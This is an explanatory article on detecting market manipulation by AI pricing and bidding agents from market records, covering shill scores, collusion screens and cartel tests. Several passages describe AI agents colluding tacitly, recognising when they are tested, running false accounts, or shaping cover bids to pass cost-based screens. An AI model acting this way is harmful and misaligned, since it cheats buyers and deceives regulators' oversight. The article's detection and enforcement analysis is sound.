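# Detecting manipulative AI agents from market behaviour alone

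## What market records contain and what inspection adds

An AI agent in a market is a program that decides what to bid, charge or buy for a firm or a person, usually without anyone approving each decision. Like human traders, agents can manipulate a market by pushing up a price with bids that nobody means to honour, agreeing with rivals on who will win a contract, or holding prices above the competitive level. Auction sites and competition authorities, which enforce the law against cartels, have long searched records of bids and prices for signs of this conduct among people. Agents can coordinate without a secret meeting, so there may be no meeting for investigators to discover. But agents also leave evidence that human traders do not, such as written instructions, logs, and a program that an investigator can run again.

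Automated pricing is already common in some trades. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, cites evidence from Amazon, where repricing software is widespread, and from German petrol stations. In German localities with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. This suggests that the software did more than make stations better run, since that ought to have helped a lone adopter too. The evidence leaves open how the software raised margins.

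### Auctions and posted prices

Governments often buy roads and school meals through procurement auctions, in which the bidders are sellers and the lowest bid wins. In a first-price auction, the winner receives what it bid. Suppose a town wants a road resurfaced and three firms submit sealed bids of $100,000, $104,000 and $110,000. The first firm wins the job and receives $100,000. No firm sees another's bid before the deadline, so each has to guess what the others will bid.

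In an ascending auction, bids are open and rise until only one bidder is left. On eBay, according to *Automatic bidding*, a bidder enters a maximum and the site raises the bid in small steps, just far enough to keep that bidder in the lead. If Ann's maximum is $50, Ben's is $40 and the step is $1, Ann wins at $41. Because Ann's price depends on Ben's maximum, a dishonest seller might want to invent a rival bidder to raise it.

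A reserve price is the lowest price the seller will accept. O'Reilly's *Reserve Judgment*, a page of advice for eBay users, describes an item that starts at $1 with a reserve of $20. A single bidder enters a maximum of $25. The price rises to $20 even though nobody is bidding against him, because eBay raises the price to the reserve once a bidder's maximum reaches it.

In most shopping, the seller posts a price instead of holding an auction, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. For example, a petrol station posts €1.80 a litre, and any driver can fill up at that price. The station across the road can also see the sign and respond within minutes with a price of €1.79 or €1.85.

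### Shills, rigged bids and tacit collusion

Manipulation here means moving a price or an outcome by deceiving other traders or secretly coordinating with them. Shill bidding is the simplest case of deceit. A shill bid comes from the seller, or from someone acting for the seller, and is meant to push up the price that a real buyer pays. In an example from eBay's *Shill bidding policy*, John is selling an MP3 player and his girlfriend Jane bids on it without intending to buy it. Dan outbids her and wins, but pays more than he should have. Another of eBay's examples is harder for an onlooker to judge. Bob sells in volume and never wants to sell at a loss, so he has someone bid on his auctions up to the price he needs. He could have set a reserve price instead, which eBay allows. The buyer might pay the same amount either way, but using a shill bidder is dishonest.

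Bid rigging is an agreement among bidders on who will win and at what price. In the road example, the first firm might have bid $92,000 if the firms were competing, but the three agree that it will win at $100,000. The other two then submit higher bids to make the auction look competitive. Investigators call these cover bids or complementary bids. They are the most frequent form of bid rigging, according to the US Department of Justice's *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*. Conspirators may also stay out of an auction, take turns winning, or collect their share afterwards as the winner's subcontractors.

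Firms can collude tacitly without any agreement or message. Each of the two petrol stations keeps its price at €1.85 because it expects the other to match any cut at once, so a cut would win few customers and reduce both stations' margins. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022), a review of the economics and the American case law, contrasts how economists and courts treat such conduct. Economists define collusion as firms sustaining high prices by rewarding one another for keeping them up and punishing whoever lowers them, whereas courts ask how the conduct came about. Between 1928 and 1940 the three largest American tobacco companies charged almost identical prices and changed them in tandem, and they lost their case in 1946 although the government had no evidence of an express agreement. More recent courts have nearly always wanted evidence of an overt act of communication.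 Justice Stephen Breyer thought interdependent pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, since a judge can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. If pricing agents reach the same result without communicating, current law may not cover them.

Judging whether a price is too high requires a competitive benchmark, meaning the bids or prices to expect if each firm acted alone in its own interest. The benchmark is built from best responses. A bidder's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. For example, a road firm with costs of $90,000 might estimate that a bid of $95,000 would win 80% of the time, a bid of $100,000 50% of the time, and a bid of $105,000 20% of the time. Its average profits would be $4,000, $5,000 and $3,000, so its best response is to bid $100,000. Chassang and Ortner define a firm as competitive if it always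 plays the best response for its immediate profit.

A firm that bids $110,000 month after month and never wins does not meet this definition. Cover bidders behave this way, but so do some innocent firms. A bidder can misjudge its rivals or make mistakes. A manufacturer may price below cost for a while because experience will make later work cheaper. A builder with a long backlog has reason to bid higher. The US Department of Justice warns that a firm may lawfully submit a bid it expects to lose, for instance because it is too busy for the job but wants to stay on the bidders' list.

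### Two suppliers within one per cent

Suppose two suppliers bid every month for a town's gravel contract, and their bids are always within 1 per cent of each other. They could be running a cartel, in which the supplier whose turn it is to win bids $50,000 and the other bids $50,400 in order to lose. They could also have equal costs. If both buy from the same quarry, pay the same wages, drive the same distance and add a thin margin, their bids will be nearly the same. It is impossible to tell from the bids alone which explanation is right. *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), an OECD background note for competition officials by Despina Pachnou and Daniel Westrik, lists a cartel, tacit collusion and coincidence as possible causes of correlated prices. Only the cartel is an offence in most countries.

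An authority can still turn the closeness of the bids into a screen, a statistical test on market records that flags conduct for investigation. For example, it could flag any pair of suppliers whose bids fall within 1 per cent of each other in at least ten months of the year. Suppose it tried this rule on 100 pairs known to rig their bids and 100 known to be honest, and the rule flagged 70 of the rigged pairs and 15 of the honest ones (the numbers are invented). The rule's power, the share of guilty cases it flags, would be 70 per cent, and its false-positive rate, the share of honest cases it flags, would be 15 per cent. A stricter rule that required close bids in all twelve months might flag 40 rigged pairs and 4 honest ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the authority cannot eliminate both as long as some honest pairs have equal costs. The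 chance that a flagged pair is guilty depends on both rates and on how common rigging is.

Flagging too many cases is impractical as well as unjust. South Korea's competition authority launched an automatic bid-rigging score in 2006, but the OECD reports that so many scores were high that the authority struggled to choose which cases to investigate. The authority had reworked the system by 2018. Of the 16 cases it investigated and sanctioned with the system's help between 2007 and 2021, 13 date from 2018 or later.

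One remedy is to require several signs at once. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiple tests can reduce false positives. The gravel suppliers would look more suspicious if they also took turns winning and the loser regularly worked as a subcontractor. But this approach would miss a cartel that shows only one of the signs.

A cartel may also stop producing the narrow gap between bids that the screen detects. The losing bid in a rigged auction is only for show, so the conspirators can raise it from $50,400 to $53,000 at no cost as soon as they suspect that someone is measuring the gap. The screen then loses most of its power to detect cartels, but its false-positive rate stays the same because honest suppliers with equal costs have no reason to change their bids.

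### Who holds which evidence

The kind of agent partly determines what else an investigator could examine. A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error which actions are profitable. Most of the older pricing experiments used a type called a Q-learner, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each price in each situation. It tries a price, observes the profit, corrects the estimate, and increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. The table contains no words, but an investigator can use it to look up how the program would respond to a rival's price cut.

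A language-model agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It receives instructions in ordinary sentences, together with recent prices, and writes back a price, often after some written reasoning. This matters commercially because, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Q-learners often need long training and competitors may exploit them, whereas a language model comes already trained and can work in many markets. Anthropic has published a blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents, cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). In experiments, both Q-learners and language-model agents have reached prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude. Regulators can ask about different things for each kind of agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) lists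 the model, the wording of the prompt and the data the agent can see among the relevant differences between language-model agents, and none of these appears in a list of bids.

The market operator, such as a procurement office, auction site or exchange, holds that list, the market record. According to a table that the OECD takes from Fazekas and Tóth, an ideal procurement record would contain every bidder's name and tax number, every bid price, the exact time of submission, the winners and losers, and later the subcontractors and their shares. Real records contain less. Some national platforms store only winning bids, and there the gravel suppliers would go unnoticed, because the 1 per cent gap cannot be computed without the losing bid. Outsiders see less than the operator does. eBay's bid history lists bids and retractions, but only the seller sees usernames, while other members see labels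 such as "Bidder 1". A buyer who suspects a shill therefore has little evidence beyond the pattern of bids.

Prompts and logs belong to the firm that deploys the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that platforms keep agents' messages to each other, bids and prices, calls to other software, and memory reads and writes for later investigation. Such records could settle the case of the gravel suppliers. An instruction to stay just above the other supplier's figure would point to rigging, while logs showing both agents working upwards from the same quarry's price list would support the innocent explanation. Less clear logs may not help, because agents built on similar models can produce similar bids without coordinating. The paper describes telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge of monitoring.

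De Cooman observes in *Without Any Prejudice* that a firm's own data are reliable, but an authority cannot ask for them without alerting the firm. In American civil cases, plaintiffs can demand private documents during discovery, but since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) they must first show that an agreement is plausible, and parallel prices are not enough. Authorities and plaintiffs therefore often have to use market records to justify the inspection they need to interpret those records.

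Inspection can also cover a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers read activations with probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of a property such as deception. A firm that rents a language model over the internet receives only text, while the weights and activations stay with the developer. An authority would then have to approach both companies, and the developer may know nothing about the gravel market. A firm that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines can record everything itself. The OECD, in a note for a December 2025 meeting, expects autonomous agents to make it harder to attribute conduct to a firm, and suggests that authorities may have to look at how firms design and oversee their systems instead of relying only on proof of intent.

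Testing requires only the ability to run the agent, not these files. Chassang and Ortner, citing the economist Joseph Harrington, note that a court cannot observe an intention to collude that stays in someone's head, but one can simulate a program's reactions. An investigator could show the gravel agent an invented history in which the rival suddenly drops its bid by 5 per cent, and watch whether the agent competes for the next contract or starts a price war. The actual record may contain no such drop because the arrangement has held. To test a language-model agent, the investigator also needs the firm's prompt and the data it feeds in; without them, the test would be of a different agent. The agent must also not recognise the test, a risk Chassang and Ortner illustrate with the Volkswagen cars whose software kept emissions low in the laboratory but not on the road.

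## Shill bidding on online auction sites

On eBay, a dishonest seller can use automatic bidding to find out the most a buyer will pay. Take again the auction in which Ann has entered a maximum of $50 and Ben one of $40, so that Ann leads at $41. eBay keeps Ann's maximum secret. The seller logs in under another name and bids $43.50, and the site raises Ann's bid by one $1 step above his, to $44.50. He bids $45.50 and then $47.50, and each time Ann's bid goes to $1 above his. Then he bids $49.50. A full step would take the price to $50.50, but it stops at $50 because the site never bids more than a buyer's maximum. The seller now knows Ann's maximum, so he stops bidding, and Ann pays $9 more than she would have without his bids.

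Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, call this strategy "Discover-and-Stop" and estimate that it accounts for 1.39 per cent of all bids on eBay. They attribute its success to the site's automatic bidding system and the predictability of other people's bids. For example, a shill can more easily stop just below a buyer's maximum if the buyer tends to bid in round numbers.

The seller has to stop in time, because a bid of $51 would make his own account the winner and leave him without a buyer. In *The effect of different reserve prices on auction outcomes*, a field experiment on eBay, five cards went unsold because the experimenters' own confederate won them. The mistake need not be expensive on eBay, however, because the site lets the seller offer the item to the next-highest bidder, here Ann, if the winner fails to pay (Marshall 2023, *Identification in English Auctions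 with Shill Bidding*).

Marshall also shows that the final price is weak evidence of shill bidding. With or without a shill, the price falls between the second-highest and highest amounts that honest buyers would pay, give or take one bidding step. Here, that range is $40 to $50. A real third bidder willing to pay $49.50 could have left the same list of bids as the seller's false account. Anyone looking for shills in market records therefore has to examine many auctions.

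### The shill score

Over many auctions, a shill should behave differently from a genuine buyer. The shill works for one seller, so it keeps turning up in that seller's auctions, and it loses nearly all of them on purpose. It raises the price often and in small amounts, since a big jump could scare off the buyer or win the auction by accident. It also has reason to start early and drop out before the end, so that people who bid by hand have time to respond.

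Trevathan (2007) turned these traces into a shill score from 0 to 10, which he devised with Wayne Read. For every bidder in a seller's auctions, the method calculates six ratings between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. To test it, the researchers ran auctions with 26 people and play money, and secretly told one of them to drive up prices. The table gives the ratings from ten of these auctions for the shill, who used the name Shelly, and for Ness, an honest bidder.

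| Rating | How it is worked out | Weight | Shelly | Ness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Share of the seller's auctions that the bidder entered and lost | 9 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Losing | 1 − 5 × (wins + 0.2) ÷ losses, or 0 if that is negative | 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Frequency | Number of bids, divided by half of all bids in the auction | 2 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Speed | How soon the bidder answers a rival, relative to the others | 2 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
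| Small raises | How little the bidder adds each time, relative to the others | 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Early start | How early the first bid comes, relative to the others | 2 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| **Score** | Weighted average × 10 | | **9.16** | **4.46** |

The frequency rating divides a bidder's number of bids by half of all bids, because a shill that placed more than half would win. Shelly's weighted ratings add up to 20.16, and dividing by the total weight of 22 gives 0.916, or 9.16 out of 10. Ness's add up to 9.82. The two women's bidding styles hardly differ, though Ness made smaller raises and started earlier. Ness scored lower because she entered fewer auctions and because she won items, such as a Dire Straits DVD set for $91.

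An honest bidder who keeps losing does not have this protection. In another ten auctions, where nobody was driving up prices, the top score of 6.28 went to a bidder who had entered four auctions, bid early and quickly, and lost all four. When Trevathan applied the method to eBay auctions of handheld computers, the most suspicious bidder scored 7.16. That bidder had entered eight of one seller's ten auctions and won none. Trevathan concluded that the score had detected definite shill behaviour, but nobody knows whether the bidder was a shill or a bargain hunter with a low limit.

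Buying agents would make this mistake more common. Suppose a buyer tells an agent to get a certain phone for no more than $400, and the phone usually sells for $450. The agent bids on every listing, answers rivals within seconds, always raises by the minimum and always loses. After ten auctions by one seller, its score would be about 9, the same as Shelly's. Even if the agent also bid on every other seller's phones, its score would not fall, because the presence rating counts only the share of this seller's auctions that the bidder entered.

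### Shilling in the field

Researchers have measured what shilling earns by doing it themselves. *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) summarises several such trials. Engelberg and Williams listed 30 pairs of Chicago Cubs tickets and used Discover-and-Stop in the last five minutes of some of the auctions. Tickets that sold in those auctions went for an average of $76.65, about 4 per cent more than the $73.79 average in the others. Nikitkov and Bay sold computer memory cards and shilled in half of their auctions, where the average price was 16 to 44 per cent higher. The gains may differ partly because the auctions had different numbers of real buyers. A shill can raise the price by at most the gap between the two highest limits set by real buyers, and that gap shrinks as more buyers join.

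The ticket trial also casts doubt on one trace, the time shills leave for the buyer to respond. An automatic bid responds instantly, so a shill facing one can bid just before the close. Shills do not always make small raises either. Grether and colleagues varied the minimum raise on Copart, a site that auctions used cars, and identified seven bidders in Texas who were very likely shills. These bidders usually made large raises, apparently to make the auction more exciting.

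Some sellers shilled to avoid fees when eBay charged more for listings with a higher starting price. A seller could start low and have an accomplice bid up to the price he wanted, a practice known as reserve-price shilling. Kauffman and Wood looked for it by comparing auctions of identical items running at the same time. They flagged bidders who bid in one auction when they could have bid the same or less in another, since a real buyer would normally choose the cheaper one. Such bids occurred in 23 per cent of the rare-coin auctions they studied. Their test is harder to fool than a measure of speed or raise size, because it depends on whether the bid makes sense for someone who wants the coin. But it also flags collectors who trust one dealer more than another, or who never saw the other listing.

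Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how common shilling was among used Toyotas listed on eBay Motors in 2008 and 2009. Most bidders' names were hidden except for the first and last characters, so the researchers first used reputation scores and bidding habits to infer which bids came from the same person. Among bidders whose full names were visible, this matching was right about 81 per cent of the time. They then computed seven measures, six adapted from the shill score and one based on how early a bidder dropped out. They used a statistical model to sort the bidders into groups and counted those in the most shill-like groups as shills. By this count, 9 per cent of bidders were shills and 22 per cent of listings contained shill bids. The flagged listings had lower starting prices than others and, when the car sold, fetched more, by about 5.5 per cent of the car's value in a standard price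 guide.

Nobody in this sample had confessed or been caught, so the 9 per cent is the share of bidders who met the researchers' own definition of a shill. They report that last-minute bidders were less likely to be shills, and take this as evidence against a theory in which sellers shill near the end. But their measures already treat an early start and an early exit as signs of shilling, so much of that result follows from the definition. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) nevertheless cites the study as finding that nearly 10 per cent of bidders on eBay Motors are shills.

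Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu (2022), in *Shill Bidding and Information in eBay Auctions*, studied shill bidding in a laboratory, where they knew which bidders were shills. Each market had one seller, four buyers and two eBay-style auctions in a row, and in some sessions the seller could bid in the second. Sellers and buyers differed in when they bid and how many bids they made, which suggests that shills can be detected from their bids alone. But more than 70 per cent of the buyers also bid repeatedly, so repeated bidding is weak evidence of shilling. Buyers responded to a seller's bid as they would to anyone else's.

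### Where the labels come from

Machine-learning studies replace hand-set weights with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into shills and honest bidders. It needs examples of known shills, and hardly any exist. Alzahrani and Sadaoui (2018), in *Clustering and Labelling Auction Fraud Data*, made their own from 807 eBay auctions of the iPhone 7. They rated each bidder in each auction from 0 to 1 on eight indicators, much like those in the shill score, and used a program to group similar cases. They labelled every case in a group suspicious if the group's average rating was at least half a standard deviation above the overall average, a cut-off of about 0.46 for seven-day auctions. Of the 6,321 cases, 675 received the label. The data are available to other researchers as the *Shill Bidding Dataset* (2020).

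A classifier trained on these data uses the eight indicators to predict a label that Alzahrani and Sadaoui computed from the same eight indicators. It can become almost perfectly accurate by learning their cut-off, even if none of the 675 labelled as shills were shills. Two of the indicators, a low starting price and an unusually large number of bids, describe the auction rather than the bidder. An honest buyer in a busy auction that started at one cent scores the same on both as a shill would.

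Synthetic data avoid this circularity because their labels are correct. *Large-Scale Shill Bidder Detection in E-commerce* (Fire, Puzis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tsang and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic data and achieved 99.9 per cent precision for simple shills and 97.7 per cent for complex ones. But the shills in such data follow strategies that the researchers wrote, and real shills may use others.

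Fire and colleagues had by far the most data, with billions of transactions from one of the world's largest e-commerce companies and a list of 187,224 accounts that the company's own algorithms had marked as shills. They counted buying things to improve a seller's ratings as shilling, as well as bidding up prices. Their best classifier used each account's sales, purchases, feedback and registration details, and reached an AUROC of 0.912. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random guilty case above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But the company's algorithms had picked the guilty cases, so the figure measures how well the classifier reproduced the algorithms' choices. A shill that the company missed could be labelled honest, and would then count as a false alarm if the classifier caught it.

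Even if the labels are right, the classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how rare shills are. It flagged 84.5 per cent of the marked accounts and 17.3 per cent of the others. If one account in 101 is a shill, there would be about 20 false alarms for every shill caught, so fewer than 5 per cent of flagged accounts would be shills. The company could look only at the accounts with the highest scores. With ten honest accounts to every shill, 99.9 per cent of the 1,000 most suspicious accounts carried the company's mark, but with a hundred to one only 35.8 per cent did. False alarms can harm honest sellers. *Building High-Quality Auction Fraud Dataset* (2019) reports complaints from sellers that eBay wrongly accused them of shilling, removed their auctions and kept their fees.

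The auction site's operator can get better evidence than researchers can because it sees users' internet addresses. Chen and colleagues regard a bid from the seller's own address as a strong sign of shilling. It is not proof, since Trevathan notes that strangers may use the same computer in a library or internet café. Such coincidences would be much more common if a service ran buying and selling agents for thousands of customers on the same servers.

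### Many accounts, one seller

Sellers can use several false accounts. In 2001 an American grand jury charged three men who had used more than 40 names to bid in hundreds of art auctions on eBay. *Investigating Shill Bidding Behaviour Involving Colluding Bidders* (Trevathan and Read, 2007) describes how such a ring can divide its bidding. Two shills can take turns within one auction, which halves the number of bids each one makes. They can also take turns between auctions, so that each appears in only half of them, and a careful ring would mix the two methods.

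Splitting bids among several accounts lowers the shill score considerably. If Shelly had divided her ten auctions among five accounts and otherwise bid as before, each account would have entered two auctions and lost both, giving it a presence rating of 0.2 and a losing rating of 0.5. Its score would be 4.98, lower than that of the honest bidder who scored 6.28. With ten accounts, each used once, the score would drop to 3.44. Trevathan and Read count losing among the signs that a ring cannot hide, but under the published formula the losing rating also falls when the losses are split among accounts. Trevathan designed it that way because many honest eBay users bid only once, and penalising a single loss would cast suspicion on all of them.

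To catch rings of accounts that share the work of shilling, Trevathan and Read added a collusion score to the shill score. They argue that ring members will show up in the collusion score if they cooperate and in the shill score if they act alone. They tested this on simulated auctions. The argument assumes that all the shills work for one seller. *Detecting Multiple Seller Collusive Shill Bidding* (2018) considers sellers who lend each other shills, so that no bidder is tied to a particular seller. It proposes dropping the rating that such sellers can influence and searching for groups of sellers with the same suspicious bidders.

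Rings can also leave traces outside the bidding. Fire and colleagues drew a network of who had given feedback to whom. Among the marked accounts, they found 66,892 groups of three in which every pair was linked, compared with 260 among the same number of randomly chosen sellers. The marked accounts may have belonged to people who helped one another, or to single operators who praised themselves. A ring that knows about this test can stop exchanging feedback, but it would then lose the reputation the feedback was meant to build.

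*A Simple Shill Bidding Agent* (Trevathan and Read, 2007) presented a program that places shill bids, many years before language models could trade. Running 40 believable accounts by hand is harder, and newer agents could help a dishonest seller do it. An agent could plausibly fill in the registration forms, keep different hours for each account, and buy a few cheap things so that each has a history. How hard it is to create a false bidder would then depend mostly on what the site requires at registration, such as a credit card. Using several identities in one market is called false-name bidding, and buyers do it too. In some auctions of several items at once, a buyer can lower the total bill by posing as several people. Linking such accounts may require checking whether their bids move together more than strangers' bids would.

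### Auctions that make shilling unprofitable

If shills are hard to recognise, an auction site could instead choose rules that make shill bidding unprofitable. Komo and colleagues study such rules for the sale of a single item to buyers who each have a private value for it. They call an auction weakly shill-proof if the seller cannot expect to gain from false bids, and strongly shill-proof if the seller could not gain from them even knowing exactly what every buyer would pay.

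An ordinary ascending auction can be weakly shill-proof if it opens at the right price. Suppose each buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the auction opens at zero. The bidding reaches $20 with one buyer left. If the seller pushes the price to $50, the buyer will accept with a probability of 62.5 per cent, the share of values between $20 and $100 that lie above $50. The seller would earn $31.25 on average, more than the $20 on offer, so he shills. But suppose the auction had opened at $50 and the last buyer was left at $60. Pushing to $70 would succeed 75 per cent of the time and bring in $52.50 on average, so the seller does better by taking the $60. A seller who had to name one price to one buyer would choose $50. The argument extends to any distribution of values that economists call regular, meaning that v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v, where F(v) is the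 probability that a buyer's value is below v and f(v) is the density at v.

Shilling pays on eBay because two of the calculation's assumptions fail there. The first is that the seller knows only that the last buyer is still bidding, but Discover-and-Stop reveals the buyer's limit. The second is that the opening price does not affect how many people bid. On eBay a low opening price attracts bidders, and a shill lets the seller advertise a low price without having to accept it.

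In a Dutch auction, a seller cannot profit from shill bidding even if he knows what the bidders are willing to pay. The price starts high and falls until someone accepts and pays it. If a shill accepts, the auction ends and the seller keeps the item but receives no money. Komo and colleagues prove that, among auctions in which everyone can see every action, only the Dutch auction with the right minimum price both is strongly shill-proof and maximizes the seller's revenue.

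This protection makes the buyer's decision harder. In an ascending auction Ann can enter her true limit and do nothing more, but in a Dutch auction she has to guess how long she can wait before somebody else takes the item. Komo and colleagues show that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because an auction that earns the seller the most can have at most two of three properties: everyone bids just once, honest bidding is safe, and the seller cannot profit from shilling. A sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid is open to shilling, because a seller who sees the bids can add a fake one just below the highest. If the winner pays his own bid, buyers have to bid less than their true value. An ascending auction with the right opening price takes many rounds.

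A site could also charge sellers a fee that rises with the gap between the reserve price and the final price, so that a seller would lose by starting low and shilling upwards. Trevathan describes this proposal, which comes from Wang and colleagues. But the site may not want to remove shills. In Engelberg and Williams's model of eBay auctions, the company made more profit with shilling than without it. Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu argue that sites do have a reason to remove shills, because users who feel cheated can easily move to another site.

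The proofs also cover only one auction at a time. A seller with a hundred phones may accept losing one sale to his own shill if the high price makes buyers bid more for the next phone, and Komo and colleagues doubt that any design could remove this incentive entirely. They also cite Zeng (2024), on sellers who can make an auction look more popular before it begins, as a seller with many false accounts could. In that setting, the seller can manipulate any sale except one at a posted price.

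## Bid rigging in road building and school milk

Courts have convicted paving firms and dairies of bid rigging, and some of the conspirators have confessed how they did it. Researchers can therefore check whether a test catches cartels known to have existed, whereas those who study shill bidding seldom know which bidders were shills. Bid rigging also involves larger sums than shill bidding. Harrington (2011), in *Screening for Cartels*, puts public procurement auctions at 13 to 17 per cent of GDP.

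Some bidding looks suspicious even without statistical analysis. From 1957 to 1965, according to *Detecting Cartels* (2005), the suppliers of asphalt to Oklahoma's highway department all bid exactly 10.25 cents a gallon. The department gave each contract to the supplier nearest the job, which in effect divided the state into territories. The same companies were winning contracts in other states at an average of 6 cents. Freight in Oklahoma cost at most 2.48 cents a gallon, so a firm that cared only about its own profit would have undercut the others. By bidding 10.24 cents, it could have won jobs far from its own plant and kept at least 7.76 cents a gallon after paying for delivery.

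Later cartels deliberately varied their bids, so to find them economists had to work out more exactly how competing firms would bid.

### Losing bids that ignore costs

A paving firm with idle crews can bid lower than one with a full order book. Honest losing bids should follow this pattern as well as winning ones, since the losers were also trying to win. A cover bidder will never do the work, so it has no reason to calculate what the job would cost.

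Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, built a test on this difference. They studied state highway contracts on Long Island, New York, from a period when several paving firms there had formed a bidding ring. Several members bid on most jobs, one seriously and the others with higher, phony bids, rather than taking turns by staying away.

The test uses the ranking of the bids. Each firm gets a score, s, that rises with its cost advantages, such as having little other work in hand. In a logit model, the chance that firm i makes the lowest bid is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(s) over all the bidders. For example, three firms with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0 should make the lowest bid 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. If the firm with the score of 2 wins, the same formula applied to the other two shows that the firm with the score of 1 should come second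 73 per cent of the time. If those two were cover bidders who picked their numbers without looking at costs, it would come second only about half the time.

If the bidding is honest, the cost measures that predict the winner should predict the order of the losers with the same weights. Porter and Zona estimated the weights from the lowest bids and again from the ranking of the higher bids. For firms outside the ring, costs explained both the bids and their ranking. Within the ring, the ranking of the higher bids was unrelated to costs and followed a different pattern from the ring's lowest bid. Porter and Zona add that they could detect the collusion because some firms did not take part, so they had honest bidders to compare with the ring.

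School milk suits the same kind of test because one dairy's milk is much like another's and the cost of delivering it depends heavily on the distance from the plant to the school. The Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015) recounts that executives of two dairies confessed in 1993 to rigging bids for schools in the south-west of the state. The conspirators protected whichever dairy already supplied a school district by submitting deliberately high bids against it. The state sued 13 dairies on behalf of 451 districts. The U.S. Department of Justice (1994) announced the indictment of a Kentucky dairy and its president, alleging a conspiracy that ran from 1977 to June 1989.

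In *Ohio School Milk Markets* (1999), Porter and Zona compared dairies around Cincinnati with a control group of other bidders. *Assessment of collusion damages in first price auctions* (Gabrielli and Willington, 2020) summarises the results. The ring had three members, two of whom had confessed. They were more likely than other dairies to bid for districts far from their plants, and their phony bids did not rise with distance as serious bids did. Harrington reports that some bidders even bid less the further the milk had to travel, although longer deliveries cost more. One possible explanation is that a dairy charged most close to home, where its neighbours had agreed not to compete with it, and less further away, where it faced competition.

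Porter and Zona also estimated what the ring cost the schools. They related the price each district paid to the number of dairies nearby, the terms of the contract and how exposed the district was to the ring. Collusion raised prices by 6.5 per cent on average, about the cost of shipping the milk an extra 50 miles. Where a ring member was already the supplier, the increase was about 21 per cent. Gabrielli and Willington later estimated the damage at around 7 per cent, using a different method that does not need unaffected markets for comparison. But their method requires knowing which firms are in the ring, so it can measure the damage only after the cartel has been identified.

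Honest firms can fail a cost-based test if the auditor measures their costs badly. A dairy whose lorries already pass a distant school can deliver there cheaply, even though the distance suggests a high cost. A paving firm that bids only to stay on the state's list can also fail, because its bid has little to do with its costs.

A ring can pass the test if its cover bidders base their bids on realistic cost estimates. Human conspirators are reluctant to do this because each estimate takes hours of work for a job they do not want. A bidding agent that prices every contract anyway could calculate its honest bid and add 10%. Its losing bids would then follow its costs as closely as an honest firm's do.

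### Bids that should be independent and interchangeable

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, set out what competition implies for several firms' bids taken together. They assume that each firm knows its own cost but can only estimate its rivals' costs from public facts, such as where those rivals are based and how busy they are.

Even when firms compete, their bids are correlated, because a long road costs everyone more than a short one. The auditor therefore subtracts from each bid the amount predicted from public facts, such as the length of the road, the firms' distances from it and their workloads. The remainder, or residual, reflects each firm's private circumstances, so competing firms' residuals should be independent.

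Bids should also be exchangeable, meaning that they depend on firms' costs and not on their identities. Suppose Firm A is 20 miles from a job and Firm B is 80 miles away. If they swapped places, their expected bids should swap too. Likewise, if Firm A bids lower when Firm C is close to the site, it should also bid lower when Firm B is equally close. A firm that competes hard against everyone except Firm B may be colluding with it.

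The table shows how an auditor would look for residual correlation, again with invented numbers. Firm A's residual on contract 1 is +3 because the auditor's formula predicted a bid of 102 per cent of the official cost estimate and the firm bid 105 per cent. The last column shows how far a subcontractor's quote was above or below normal. The auditor does not know that firms C and D both use this subcontractor.

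| Contract | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Subcontractor's quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −4 | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | +3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | +4 | −3 | +3 | +4 | +4 |
| 4 | −3 | +4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The products of Firm A's and Firm B's residuals on each contract add up to −42. Dividing this by the square root of 42 × 50, the sums of each firm's squared residuals, gives a correlation of −0.92. Whenever Firm A bids higher than its costs suggest, Firm B bids lower, as they would if they were taking turns to win.

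Firms C and D are innocent, but their correlation of +0.94 looks just as bad because both pass on what the subcontractor charges. If the auditor finds out about the quotes and subtracts them, Firm C is left with 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, and Firm D with 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0. These two series have zero correlation.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to seal coating, in which a crew spreads oil and crushed rock over an old road to make it last longer. Their data covered Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota from 1994 to 1998. The owner of the market's largest company, Firm 2 in the study, had received a one-year prison sentence for bid rigging in the mid-1980s, and the owner of Firm 5 had paid a fine for rigging bids with him.

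They used 138 auctions for which the government's engineers had estimated the cost, and predicted each bid, as a share of that estimate, from five things:

- the firm's distance from the site
- how much of its capacity was already in use
- the distance of its nearest rival
- the free capacity of its least busy rival
- how much of its work it did in that state

The weights were much as an economist would expect. A fully booked firm bid about 17 percentage points more, relative to the estimate, than an idle one. Doubling the distance added nearly 3 points, and firms bid somewhat lower in states where they did most of their work.

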